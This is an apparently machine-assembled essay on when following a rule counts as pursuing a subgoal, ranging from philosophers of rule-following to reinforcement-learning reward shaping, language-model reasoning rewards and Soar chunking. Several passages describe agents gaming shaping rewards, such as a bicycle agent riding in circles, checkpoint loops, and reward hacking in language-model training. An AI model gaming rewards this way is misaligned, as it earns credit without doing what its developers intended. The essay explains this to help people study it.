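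Yudkowsky used a comparison of this kind to justify his strictest rules, which he called ethical injunctions. They allow no exceptions because an exception is more likely to be mistaken than correct. But the stakes matter too. If trusting a wrong table does ten times as much harm as trusting a wrong calculation, the navigator should trust the calculation instead, since 95 × 10 is more than 495 × 1.

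Smart's charge of rule worship applies to people who keep a rule even when they reliably know that breaking it would be better. A traveller is a rule worshipper if she hears that her flight will leave two hours late and still sets out at the usual time because that is her rule. On ordinary days, however, nobody could tell her from a sensible traveller. Smart also imagined sailors who revere their almanac and throw overboard anyone who mentions that a direct calculation is possible. They would steer the same course as a sensible crew until somebody offered them something better than the almanac.

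### What would make her stop

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, Railton (1984) looked for the difference in what people would do if circumstances changed. He described a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. On a professional's advice, the man learns to care about the game itself and plays better. He no longer thinks about winning during a match, but he would have given up the new approach if it had not improved his play.

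Railton applied the same idea to happiness. Someone might realize that treating friends as a means to happiness makes friendship less satisfying, and learn to care about them for their own sake. This person would not always act for the sake of happiness, but would act differently if their way of acting were incompatible with a happy life. Railton called this a counterfactual condition because it concerns what the person would do in circumstances that may never arise.

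A change in the price of a missed flight would test whether the traveller meets such a condition. If the airline starts putting latecomers on the next flight for a small charge, missing a flight might cost her 200 units instead of 600. The margin is then worth 0.09 × 200 = 18 units but still costs 30. A traveller who leaves early to catch her flights at a reasonable cost should give up the rule once she knows this. The change works like a devaluation test, except that it has to reduce the value of following the rule in general, not just on one quiet morning.

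However, compatibility with a goal isn't enough to make something a subgoal. The traveller may listen to the radio on the way and switch it off if it makes her miss a turning, but she doesn't listen in order to catch her flight. A stricter condition is needed to distinguish a means from a harmless pastime, and the tennis player meets it because he would have stopped using the new approach if it had merely failed to help.

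In Railton's main example, Juan does things for his wife Linda because he loves her, but he would try to live differently if he thought their way of life was morally indefensible. Since he cares about Linda for her own sake, his devotion is not a subgoal in the normative sense, even though it depends on a further commitment. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, replied that the conditions governing a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is, so Railton could not solve the problem by changing only the person's motives. Their objection has force for friends and spouses, but not for spending half an hour at an airport, which should depend entirely on what that time achieves.

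Railton did not expect anyone to meet his condition perfectly. In his example, Juan and Linda live apart and normally see each other every other week, but one week Juan makes an extra trip because she seems depressed. He knows that the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton judged that Juan does the wrong thing but may still be right to have the character that leads him to do it. If he were less devoted to Linda, he might become cynical and do less good over his life.

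Similarly, leaving early on a day that the traveller knows to be quiet is a mistake. But she should keep the habit that leads to this mistake if the only other habit she could keep up is deciding each time. Railton can therefore agree with Smart about the single act without requiring her to abandon the rule. He is also right to compare a disposition with the others a person could actually have. If the traveller gets a phone app that distinguishes quiet days from busy ones 95 per cent of the time, always leaving early is no longer justified, although it is still better than relying on her unaided judgment.

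### A goal that stands by

Railton's condition requires that behaviour would change, but it doesn't specify what would change it. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, suggested a mechanism while defending economists' habit of explaining behaviour by self-interest. People often help friends, vote and return calls without considering their own advantage. Pettit proposed that self-interest is still "virtually" present. People act out of habit and custom until something sets off an alarm, and then they consider how the action is harming their interests.

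Pettit compared this with a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts explain why the ball would keep to its course if something pushed it, but not why it is rolling or why it continues, because they do nothing as long as the ball is undisturbed. He found a similar idea in the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that a habit that stopped serving the agent's desires "would at once be overridden and corrected by conscious reasoning".

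*consequentialist decision procedures* (2012) gives a good reason to arrange a mind this way. Conscious oversight is too scarce and too slow to guide ordinary action, so people must mostly rely on dependable predispositions and deliberate when a situation is new or complex. Deliberating about whether to deliberate would also lead to a regress. Railton answered that people can develop habits of giving more time to some decisions than to others.

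On Pettit's account, the traveller need not think about catching her flight as she puts on her coat. That goal still controls what she does if she would rethink the rule when something went wrong. The possible alarms Pettit lists include an unfamiliar situation, an earlier bad experience in a similar one, a drift in one's own behaviour, and the sight of other people doing better. The traveller might think again if a new railway line to the airport opened, or if she missed two flights in a row despite leaving early.

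But Lewis is too optimistic in saying "at once". The overtrained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, and the professor walked to a door he knew was closed. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, holds that habitual action is automatic yet still under the agent's control. However, that control may take effect late.

Alarms also respond better to harm than to waste. If the charge for missing a flight becomes small, a traveller who always leaves early will not notice anything going wrong. She will catch 99 flights in 100 and lose 12 units on each trip. In Pettit's model, people start to think about their interests only when the results fall below a level they find acceptable, and she may be content with hers. She might notice the loss only when she hears that her colleagues leave later, occasionally pay the charge, and have more time at home. Virtual control therefore better explains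 why people drop a rule that fails them than why they drop one they no longer need.

*Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit, 2024) describes control as relatively robust success in achieving a purpose across a range of possible situations. Control is therefore a matter of degree. The traveller's goal controls her rule more firmly if many different changes in her situation would lead her to amend the rule.

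### When to think again

Reconsidering the rule too readily would defeat its purpose, because even a clear road is a reason to think again about leaving early. The traveller therefore needs a way to tell which reasons justify reconsidering. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires, and that they close off deliberation so that people can coordinate their plans with each other and with their own later actions.

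Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* builds on this view. It defines a resolution as an intention meant to withstand desires that the person expects to have later. One example is a young, healthy smoker for whom it is sensible to give up soon. She has a reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, but not if she has resolved to stop next week. The resolution seems to create its own reason, but Bratman had argued that intentions can't do this, because people could then give themselves a reason to do anything just by intending to do it.

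Holton's solution is to distinguish reconsidering a resolution from revising it. A resolution gives a person a reason not to reconsider when they are prompted by a desire it was meant to defeat. Once they do reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and they may rightly give it up. But refusing to reconsider can be mere stubbornness. Someone who resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it felt like, should reconsider if they become desperately thirsty.

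Holton cites experiments in which the psychologist Walter Mischel offered children one cookie if they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see either the one cookie or the two were much less successful at waiting. Holton suggests that the sight of the cookies made them reconsider, but he admits that such findings can be interpreted in other ways.

By this standard, the traveller should reopen the question if the airline announces a delay, but not just because she wants to finish her email. However, her temptation comes as a belief about the traffic. Holton allows that a person may revise a resolution without weakness if she becomes convinced that its premise is false, provided that the conviction isn't a rationalization prompted by the desire. The traveller may not be able to tell whether her belief about the traffic is such a rationalization.

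*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers an approach that doesn't require her to know. It treats such a conflict as a disagreement with one's own past judgment. Last week the traveller thought the margin would cut the risk by nine points, and now she thinks three. If she weights the two estimates equally, she gets six points, worth 36 units, so she should leave. She should leave as long as she gives the earlier estimate more than a third of the weight. But this protects her less than a fixed rule does, because if she were now convinced that the margin made no difference, the average would be 4.5 points, worth 27 units, and she would stay.

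Whether resolutions work is a separate question from whether it is reasonable to keep them. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects to accounts that analyse a resolution as two intentions, or as an intention backed by a desire, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that it is unclear why the additional intention or desire should persist.

Even a perfect reasoner might sometimes benefit from refusing to reconsider a decision. Gregory Kavka imagined someone being offered an enormous sum to intend to drink a toxin that causes a day of illness. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the person gets the money before the time comes to drink. By then drinking would bring only illness, but someone who foresees this may be unable to form the intention and so never get the money. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't cover this case, because the reward is for being committed to drinking,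 and drinking itself achieves nothing.

Bratman thought it irrational to drink the toxin. Holton agrees that anyone who reconsiders should refuse to drink it, but finds it harder to say whether they should reconsider. David Gauthier took a more permissive view of commitments in general. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022) quotes him as writing that it is rational to keep a commitment if one expects one's life to go better than it would have gone without any commitment. Someone who drinks the toxin meets that condition, since they are ill for a day but end up rich.

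Taken literally, Gauthier's condition gives a strange result for the traveller. Over 100 flights, when missing one meant a large loss, the rule gained her 2,400 units. If missing a flight then becomes a small loss, the rule loses her 12 units a trip, yet the condition would allow her to follow it for another 200 flights before she was worse off than if she had never adopted it. Gauthier might reply that her commitment covered only flights that would be a large loss to miss. But a rule that now only makes her worse off is no longer a means to anything she wants, however much it gained her in the past.

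### A taste for sugar

People's taste for sugar also exists because it was useful in the past. Sweetness is a sign of energy-rich food such as ripe fruit, and ancestors who sought it out presumably left more descendants. Pettit describes how such explanations work in general. A trait spreads because one of its effects helped earlier bearers reproduce, whether or not anyone aimed at that effect. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than maximizers of reproductive success, and Yudkowsky took up the phrase in 2007. People act on tastes they inherited through natural selection, without working out how to have more descendants.

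Where sugar is cheap and plentiful, eating more of it may not help people reproduce and can damage their health. Yet people still like a sweet drink after learning that it has no calories, and people who have decided not to have children still enjoy cake. The liking doesn't depend on a current goal of reproducing, so it is a heuristic that may no longer provide its original benefit.

Natural selection might eventually weaken a taste that left people with fewer descendants. This resembles Pettit's virtual control, with selection in place of the posts, but selection changes which people are born and need not change what any one of them does. Selection also isn't an agent and has no goals. The taste therefore doesn't count as a subgoal of reproduction just because selection might weaken it when it stops helping people reproduce. Someone must have reproduction as a goal and regulate the taste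 according to that goal.

The same taste for sweet food can serve other goals. A cyclist may eat sweets to avoid exhaustion and switch to another food if it works better. If someone eats cake for pleasure, their goal is pleasure, regardless of how the taste helped their ancestors.

Whose goal a rule serves also matters when everyone involved is a person. Suppose an employer pays for missed flights and therefore requires staff to leave early. An employee who doesn't care about the fares follows the rule to keep her job. If fares fall, the employer should change the rule, but the employee has good reason to follow it until the employer does. An observer who told only her about the cheaper fares, and saw her still leave early, might wrongly conclude that the rule had nothing to do with cost.

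### Conditions for pursuing a subgoal

Following a rule counts as pursuing a subgoal only if the rule has present support, meaning that it now serves the goal better than the other policies the agent could actually follow. The traveller's rule would fail a comparison with perfect calculation even though she has nothing better, and it could pass Gauthier's comparison long after it had become a waste of time.

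Leaving early is a subgoal in the normative sense only if the rule currently serves somebody's goal. This is also sufficient, because it would then be right to drop the rule once it stopped serving that goal. But to be pursuing the subgoal, a person must also be disposed to amend or abandon the rule when they learn that it no longer helps, even if they don't do so immediately or every time.

| | Does it serve the goal now? | What would happen if it stopped? | Whose goal is it? |
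|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller leaves early to catch flights | Yes | She would eventually leave later | Hers |
| The superstitious sailors use their almanac to find their position | Yes, in 99 per cent of cases | They would go on using it | Theirs |
| Staff leave early to save the employer money | Yes | The employer would change the rule | The employer's |
| People like sugar, which once helped their ancestors reproduce | Often not | They would go on liking it | Nobody's |

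The sailors have good reason to use the almanac, because it helps them find their position, but they now follow it out of reverence instead. The traveller still leaves early to catch her flight, even if she never thinks about the flight while getting ready. But she must be able to connect the cost of missing a flight with the time she leaves home, or news of cheap rebooking would not lead her to stay and finish her email.

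## A learning agent paid for reaching checkpoints

If an employer paid staff a bonus every time they left home early, whether or not they caught a flight, some might leave early on days when they weren't flying. Engineers can make the same mistake when they train a program by rewarding steps towards the result they want. They regard each step as a subgoal, but the program may come to pursue it for its own sake.

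In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then gets a reward, which may be zero or negative, and moves to a new state. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that gives the largest expected total of discounted rewards:

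r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ usually makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Randløv's (1998) *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, gives the example of an agent that runs a factory machine. The agent is indifferent to temperature itself, but it learns that very high temperatures lead to punishment and acts to lower them. Keeping the machine cool is therefore a subgoal in the normative sense.

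### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv's agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle with a punishment for each fall as its only feedback. It received measurements of the bicycle's lean and handlebar position, and it could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then added the task of riding to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle on such a circle heads towards a distant goal about half the time, so the agent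 earned rewards on every lap and lost none while riding away.

Engineers call such extra rewards shaping rewards, and the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) gives "heuristic rewards" as a synonym. They help when the natural reward comes too rarely to learn from, as in chess, where it comes only at the end of the game. But they can easily distract the agent. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describe a robot footballer that gets a reward for reaching the ball as well as for scoring. It may learn to vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score.

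A small example shows when this happens. Suppose that an agent is two steps from its goal, with a checkpoint halfway. Reaching the goal earns 4 and ends the task. The designer adds a bonus of 1 each time the agent enters the checkpoint, from which it can go on to the goal or step back to the start. With a discount of 0.9, going on to the goal is worth

1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

But the agent can also re-enter the checkpoint every second step, and doing this for ever is worth

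1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy is therefore never to reach the goal. The designer wanted the agent at the checkpoint only because the goal lies beyond it, but the bonus counts towards the agent's total whatever happens next. By the standard of its own rewards, entering the checkpoint is a final goal. Removing the reward at the goal would not change the agent's behaviour, so it would fail a devaluation test for that reward. It need not represent the checkpoint as a goal, however, because it may have only stored values for its actions, like the habitual rats. (Agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is a different problem.)

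The designer could raise the reward at the goal to 5, which would make continuing to the goal worth 5.5. But if the discount were 0.99, the loop would be worth about 50, so the reward at the goal would also have to be about 50. Giving the bonus only once would end the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers. Suppose a one-step shortcut from the start to the goal is worth 4. The route through the checkpoint is worth 3.6 without the bonus and 4.6 with it, so the bonus would make the agent take the longer route.

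### Paying back the bonus

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is usually an estimate of how promising the state is. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns the extra reward

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

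For each move, the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the checkpoint has a potential of 1, and the start and the goal have 0. Entering the checkpoint then adds 0.9 to the agent's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.9 at the time of entry, so the gain and the loss cancel.

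| Extra reward | Going on to the goal | Going back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0 |
| 1 for each entry to the checkpoint | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 5.26 |
| Difference in potential | 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6 | 0 |

The proof works in the same way for a path of any length. An agent that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on receives these shaping rewards in total:

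[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy and their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping, apart from rescaling all the rewards, gives this guarantee without further assumptions about the environment. The flat bonus of 1 is harmless if the reward at the goal is 5 and there is no shortcut, but the designer has to know both facts. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

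The cancellation depends on two conditions. First, states that end a task must have a potential of zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes from earlier work. If a dead end beside the start ended the task and had a potential of 5, the agent would gain 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 by entering it and would never lose that reward later. It would choose the dead end over going on to the goal, which could give it only 3.6.

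The other condition is that the shaping reward uses the same discount as the total reward, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) specifies in its version for agents that act over many turns. Parr mentions that engineers sometimes leave the discount out. With the discount left out and a checkpoint potential of 10, entering would give a reward of 10, and leaving one step later would give a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9. Each round trip would then give a net gain of 1, and the loop would again be worth 5.26. Going on to the goal would be worth 10 + 0.9 × (4 − 10) = 4.6, the same as with the flat bonus.

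### A belief instead of an end

Many learning agents keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such agents. One received potential-based shaping rewards. The other received none, but each of its Q-values started higher by the potential of the corresponding state. Wiewiora proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, they change their Q-values by the same amounts.

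In the checkpoint example, suppose the first agent starts with all its estimates at zero and both agents have a learning rate of 0.1. When the first agent enters the checkpoint, it gets a shaping reward of 0.9, so it raises its estimate for that move by 0.09. The second gets no shaping reward, but it already estimates the checkpoint at 1, which is worth 0.9 one step earlier, so it also raises its estimate by 0.09. If both then step back to the start, they lower their estimates for the move back by about 0.092. The two tables still differ by the potential of each state, but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, the two agents behave alike.

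The designer's heuristic therefore acts as an initial belief about how promising the checkpoint is. Experience can correct that belief but not the flat bonus, because entering the checkpoint really does earn 1 every time. Someone who inspected the shaped agent's rewards might see the reward for entering the checkpoint and wrongly conclude that the agent valued the checkpoint for its own sake, unless they also noticed the matching penalty for leaving.

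*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under unrealistically strict conditions, since the two agents must have the same experiences. For agents that use tables, this condition is less demanding than it seems, because both agents choose each action with the same probabilities and so are equally likely to have any given series of experiences. But many modern agents estimate values with a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state that a designer could set in advance. Wiewiora thought that shaping might have an advantage over setting initial values when states vary continuously.

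### Where good potentials come from

The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy. As Klassen points out, the shaped value of every state would then be zero, which would make learning easy. But a designer who knew these values would hardly need a learning agent, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate that is easier to compute.

Klassen describes two such estimates from the experiments of Ng and colleagues. In the first, an agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each step costs 1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the number of rows and columns still to cross, divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps from the goal has a potential of −10. In the second, the agent must collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. If it has *n* flags and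 the journey takes about *t* steps, the potential is

Φ = −(5 − *n* − 0.5)/5 × *t*

If *t* is 30, reaching the first flag raises the potential from −27 to −21. The designer has written the flags into the potential as subgoals, but the agent gains from them only by finishing the task sooner.

Counting rows and columns gives the exact number of moves needed to cross a simpler grid in which every move succeeds and there are no walls. In *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, Geffner credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with showing that many heuristics come from simplifying a problem in this way. In the 15-puzzle, for example, adding up each tile's distance from its proper place gives the number of moves needed to solve an easier puzzle in which tiles can slide over one another.

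Modern planning programs derive such estimates automatically, often by ignoring the facts that an action makes false. Suppose a robot has to do one job in each of two other rooms and then return. It needs five actions, three moves and two jobs. In the simplified problem, the robot still counts as being in the first room after it leaves, so it doesn't need the return move and four actions are enough. The estimate is too low, but it still indicates which states are closer to the goal.

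Designers can also get potentials from other sources. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that interprets images and text, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) converts a set of subgoals into potentials. All these estimates can be wrong, and one that ignores walls may lead an agent into a dead end. Parr notes that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy remains the same.

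### Subgoals with their own rewards

An agent can also have explicit subgoals without valuing them for their own sake. In reinforcement learning, an option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the doorway and stop there". The agent solves a subtask to obtain the option, learns what results from following it, and then plans with it much as it would with a single action. The subtask has its own rewards, which the agent uses to learn the option but not to judge the finished plan.

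Designers often define a subtask only as reaching a certain place as quickly as possible. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can go wrong in a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. On the direct way to the doorway is an area where each step gives a reward of −1. The best route goes around it and, with a discount of 0.99, is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. An agent that learns only to reach the doorway quickly will walk straight through that area, so it reaches the subgoal but loses reward that the subgoal was meant to help it earn.

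In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent keeps all the rewards of the original task and gets a bonus for stopping in the right kind of state. When it stops, it receives the estimated value of that state plus the bonus. For example, if the doorway has an estimated value of 0.9 and the designer sets the stopping value at 1, the bonus is 0.1. Because of the bonus, the agent learns to reach the doorway by going around the area where it would lose reward. Otherwise the subtask would be much the same as the original task, and the agent would probably learn nothing new.

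Sutton and colleagues compared planning with each kind of option, giving the planner accurate models of the options and of single moves. The planner found the best route in every case, but much faster with the reward-respecting option. With the shortest-path option, it was slower than with single moves alone, perhaps because it had to evaluate an extra choice at every state or because that option was rarely part of a good route.

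In this design, the agent represents the doorway as a subgoal, and going there is justified only as a means to reward. If going there no longer led to reward, a planner with an updated model would stop choosing the option, although the option would still lead to the doorway. The bonus can't cause a loop like the one at the checkpoint because it never counts towards the reward for the whole task.

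### Rewarding steps in a language model's reasoning

Developers who train language models to reason face a problem similar to the one in the bicycle example, because a model may be rewarded only for its final answer after a long chain of reasoning. One remedy is to train a second model to score the intermediate steps. According to *SHAPE* (2026), such scoring models need expensive human annotation and are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. SHAPE instead rewards increases in an estimate of how promising the reasoning is. It also varies the discount with the length of the reasoning to discourage wordiness. It is therefore meant to influence which responses score best as well as to speed up learning.

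*TACO* (2026) applies the idea to models that use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. It tests whether the model would answer correctly before and after using a tool, and rewards the improvement. This reward has the form of a difference in potential with a discount of 1. But *TACO* claims only a "soundness argument" for its method, because its training procedure doesn't apply the reward step by step as the theorem requires, and the answers from these tests only approximate the value of each state.

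Shaping rewards can also have no effect under Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method that samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If developers add up the shaping rewards over each response before comparing responses, the total adds −Φ(question) to every score, provided that the potentials meet the theorem's conditions and the discount is 1. Subtracting the average then removes this term. Shaping can help only if the procedure credits individual steps.

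*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does add up the differences over a whole response, but it gives the final response a potential based on the quality of its reasoning. The sum is therefore a bonus that varies between responses, whereas a final potential of zero would give them all the same sum. The paper presents this as preserving the best policy, but Ng's theorem doesn't guarantee that. The bonus may still be a good idea, since developers may want better reasoning as well as correct answers.

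Developers may also want to update the potential during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses estimates of a response's length as potentials, recommends keeping them fixed because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover potentials that change along with the policy. But *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the guarantee still holds when potentials change. The two can be reconciled. The terms still cancel if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same value that was added when it entered, but not if the potential has risen in between and the new value is subtracted.

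Many developers don't attempt to meet these conditions. The language models in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* write reward rules for other agents, and the rules may include milestone bonuses and penalties for lack of progress. The paper states that such rules carry no guarantee, and warns that bonuses given at every step can encourage agents to prolong a task.

### When learning stops early

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may never find. Wiewiora's result makes the agent's starting estimates important. If they are too low, the time the agent needs to reach a goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In a predictable environment, optimistic estimates make this growth much slower. A badly chosen potential can therefore delay learning so much that the agent never finds the goal in practice.

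Even an ideal potential can fail to help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested one on a 25-by-25 grid and found that how quickly the agent learned depended on its initial Q-values. With an ideal potential, the best action in each state has a shaped value of zero and all the others are negative. If the agent's Q-values also start at zero, trying the best action doesn't change its Q-value, so the action looks no better than those the agent hasn't tried. Starting the Q-values slightly below zero solves this, because the best action then stands out as soon as the agent tries it.

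Shaping that satisfies the theorem can even produce a loop. Suppose the start also leads to a dead end, which the agent can leave only by going back, and the designer has mistakenly given this dead end a potential of 5. The agent's estimates start at zero, it happens to try the dead end first, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for entering the dead end rises to 0.45, while its estimate for the untried checkpoint stays at zero. The agent therefore keeps going back to the dead end. Its estimate for doing so eventually falls but never reaches zero, so the agent never tries the checkpoint, even though going through it to the goal is still the best policy.

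From outside, this agent looks just like the one that loops because of a flat bonus. An experimenter could tell them apart by repeatedly leading each to the goal while it is still learning. The agent with the wrong potential would eventually start going to the goal by itself, while the agent with the flat bonus would return to its loop. But if training has ended, the experimenter can't run this test, and the agent with the wrong potential will keep going to the dead end.

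## Two designs that record what each rule is for

A badly chosen potential can keep an agent returning to a dead end. The designer added the potential to help the agent finish the task sooner, but the agent stores only numbers, so it can't look up that purpose. Other designs keep more of the reasoning inside the agent. Soar, a program researchers have used and revised since the early 1980s, solves problems by pursuing subgoals, then stores rules that make those subgoals unnecessary. It builds each rule from a record of what the solution depended on. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* proposed a goal system that nobody has built. In it, every subgoal is a belief about what leads to what, and every shortcut keeps a link to the subgoal it serves.

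### How Soar turns a subgoal into a rule

Soar descends from the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon wrote with Clifford Shaw in the late 1950s. The General Problem Solver used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet carry out that operation, it took on the subgoal of making the operation possible. Getting into the car to drive to work is a subgoal of this kind.

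*Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates the first version of Soar to 1982 and credits it to John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar is a cognitive architecture, which Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes as the machinery that stays the same from task to task while an agent's knowledge changes. A Soar agent acts by choosing operators, steps such as moving a block or adding two numbers. While the expert's rule in FIXIT leads straight to checking the plug, Soar has separate rules to propose operators, compare them, and carry out the chosen one. All the rules that match the situation fire together, and a fixed procedure then chooses an operator.

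Sometimes the rules don't settle what to do. They may propose nothing, propose several operators without favouring one, or choose an operator that the agent doesn't know how to carry out. In Soar this is an impasse, and the architecture creates a subgoal to resolve it. If the agent reaches another impasse while working on the subgoal, Soar creates a further subgoal below it.

In *Chunking in Soar* (1985), Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell traced this process on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one empty cell. The rows start as 2 3 1; empty 8 4; 7 6 5, and the player has to change them to 1 2 3; 8 empty 4; 7 6 5. The programmers had told the agent to get the empty cell into the centre first and then put the tiles in place one by one.

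The agent chose the operator for placing the empty cell but had no rule for carrying it out, so Soar created a subgoal to do this by sliding tiles. Tiles 2, 7 and 8 could all slide into the empty cell and no rule favoured any of them, so Soar created a second subgoal to choose between them. The agent began by evaluating tile 8, but it had no rule for this either, and Soar created a third subgoal. The agent tried the slide in its working memory, found that the empty cell ended up in the centre, and marked the move as a success. This resolved the second and third impasses. Soar deleted both subgoals, along with everything in working memory that belonged only to them, and the agent slid tile 8.

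Before the third subgoal disappeared, Soar made a new rule from it. The "if" part came from facts that existed before the subgoal and that Soar's existing rules used while working on it. The "then" part was the result, here the mark of success. Soar also replaced the labels of particular objects with variables, so that the rule could apply to other objects in the same relations. The rule was roughly that if a move being evaluated brings the empty cell to where it should be, and every tile is either in place or doesn't matter yet, the move is a success. It did not mention tile 8, because working on the subgoal had not required identifying the tile being moved.

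Laird and colleagues call this process chunking and the resulting rule a chunk, after a psychological theory of how people group items in memory. When a similar situation comes up, the chunk supplies the result immediately, so Soar reaches no impasse and creates no subgoal. According to the *Procedural Knowledge Learning* chapter of the current Soar manual, a single chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings.

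The agent has gone from resembling the novice repairer to resembling the expert. It no longer represents the subgoal of finding out whether the move would work, as it did the first time, although the evaluation is still justified only as a means of solving the puzzle.

### What the rule keeps

The expert's rule about plugs does not indicate its purpose, but the Eight Puzzle chunk specifies where the empty cell should be. If the target changes from the centre to a corner, the chunk approves moves to the corner instead. The agent would therefore pass something like a devaluation test without working out the results of its moves.

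A rat could pass in the same way if it had the rule "if there is a lever and you want food, press". It would stop pressing when it no longer wanted food, but if it were still hungry, it would keep pressing even after seeing somebody disconnect the lever from the food supply. To find out whether an agent still reasons about the connection between an action and its result, an experimenter has to change both the connection and the value of the result.

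Soar can fail such a test. Suppose that tile 8 gets stuck and the programmer gives the agent a rule that it won't move. Without the chunk, the agent would simulate the slide in its working memory, see that nothing happened, and consider another tile. The chunk makes the agent accept the slide without simulating it, because the chunk came from reasoning that didn't include a check for stuck tiles. The agent discovers the problem only when it tries to move the tile. The chunk has prevented the impasse that would have acted like one of Pettit's alarms.

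Soar does withdraw some conclusions automatically. In one of Laird's examples, a robot has a rule that proposes moving forward when nothing blocks its path. When an object comes within range, the rule no longer matches and Soar removes the proposal. But the rule itself remains. A chunk that came from bad reasoning also stays in long-term memory and fires whenever its conditions hold.

Chunks can also make an agent look as if it were following a plan. In the Eight Puzzle, placing tile 3 may require moving tile 2 out of its proper place and then back again. The computer scientist Richard Korf had written a program that stored a complete sequence of moves for each such case. Laird and colleagues got the same kind of behaviour from Soar without storing any sequence. The agent learned a separate chunk for each choice of move, and each move created the situation that triggered the next chunk. An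 observer who assumed the agent had a plan would predict its moves correctly, even though its memory contained no such plan.

### Rules that are too narrow, too broad or too slow

A chunk can only be as general as the reasoning it summarizes. If the agent explores several moves that fail before it finds a good one, the chunk's conditions may include facts that mattered only to the failed attempts. The chunk then fails to apply in cases where it would have been useful. Laird and colleagues had an experimental version that removed such facts by analysing which facts the result depended on, but did not use it for their published results.

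The way an agent represents its situation also affects how general its chunks can be. Korf's program stored the Eight Puzzle as a list of positions, with the position of tile 1 first, tile 2 second, and so on. A program using this list can't look up a position without using the tile's number. Any chunk would therefore refer to particular tiles, even if only their positions mattered.

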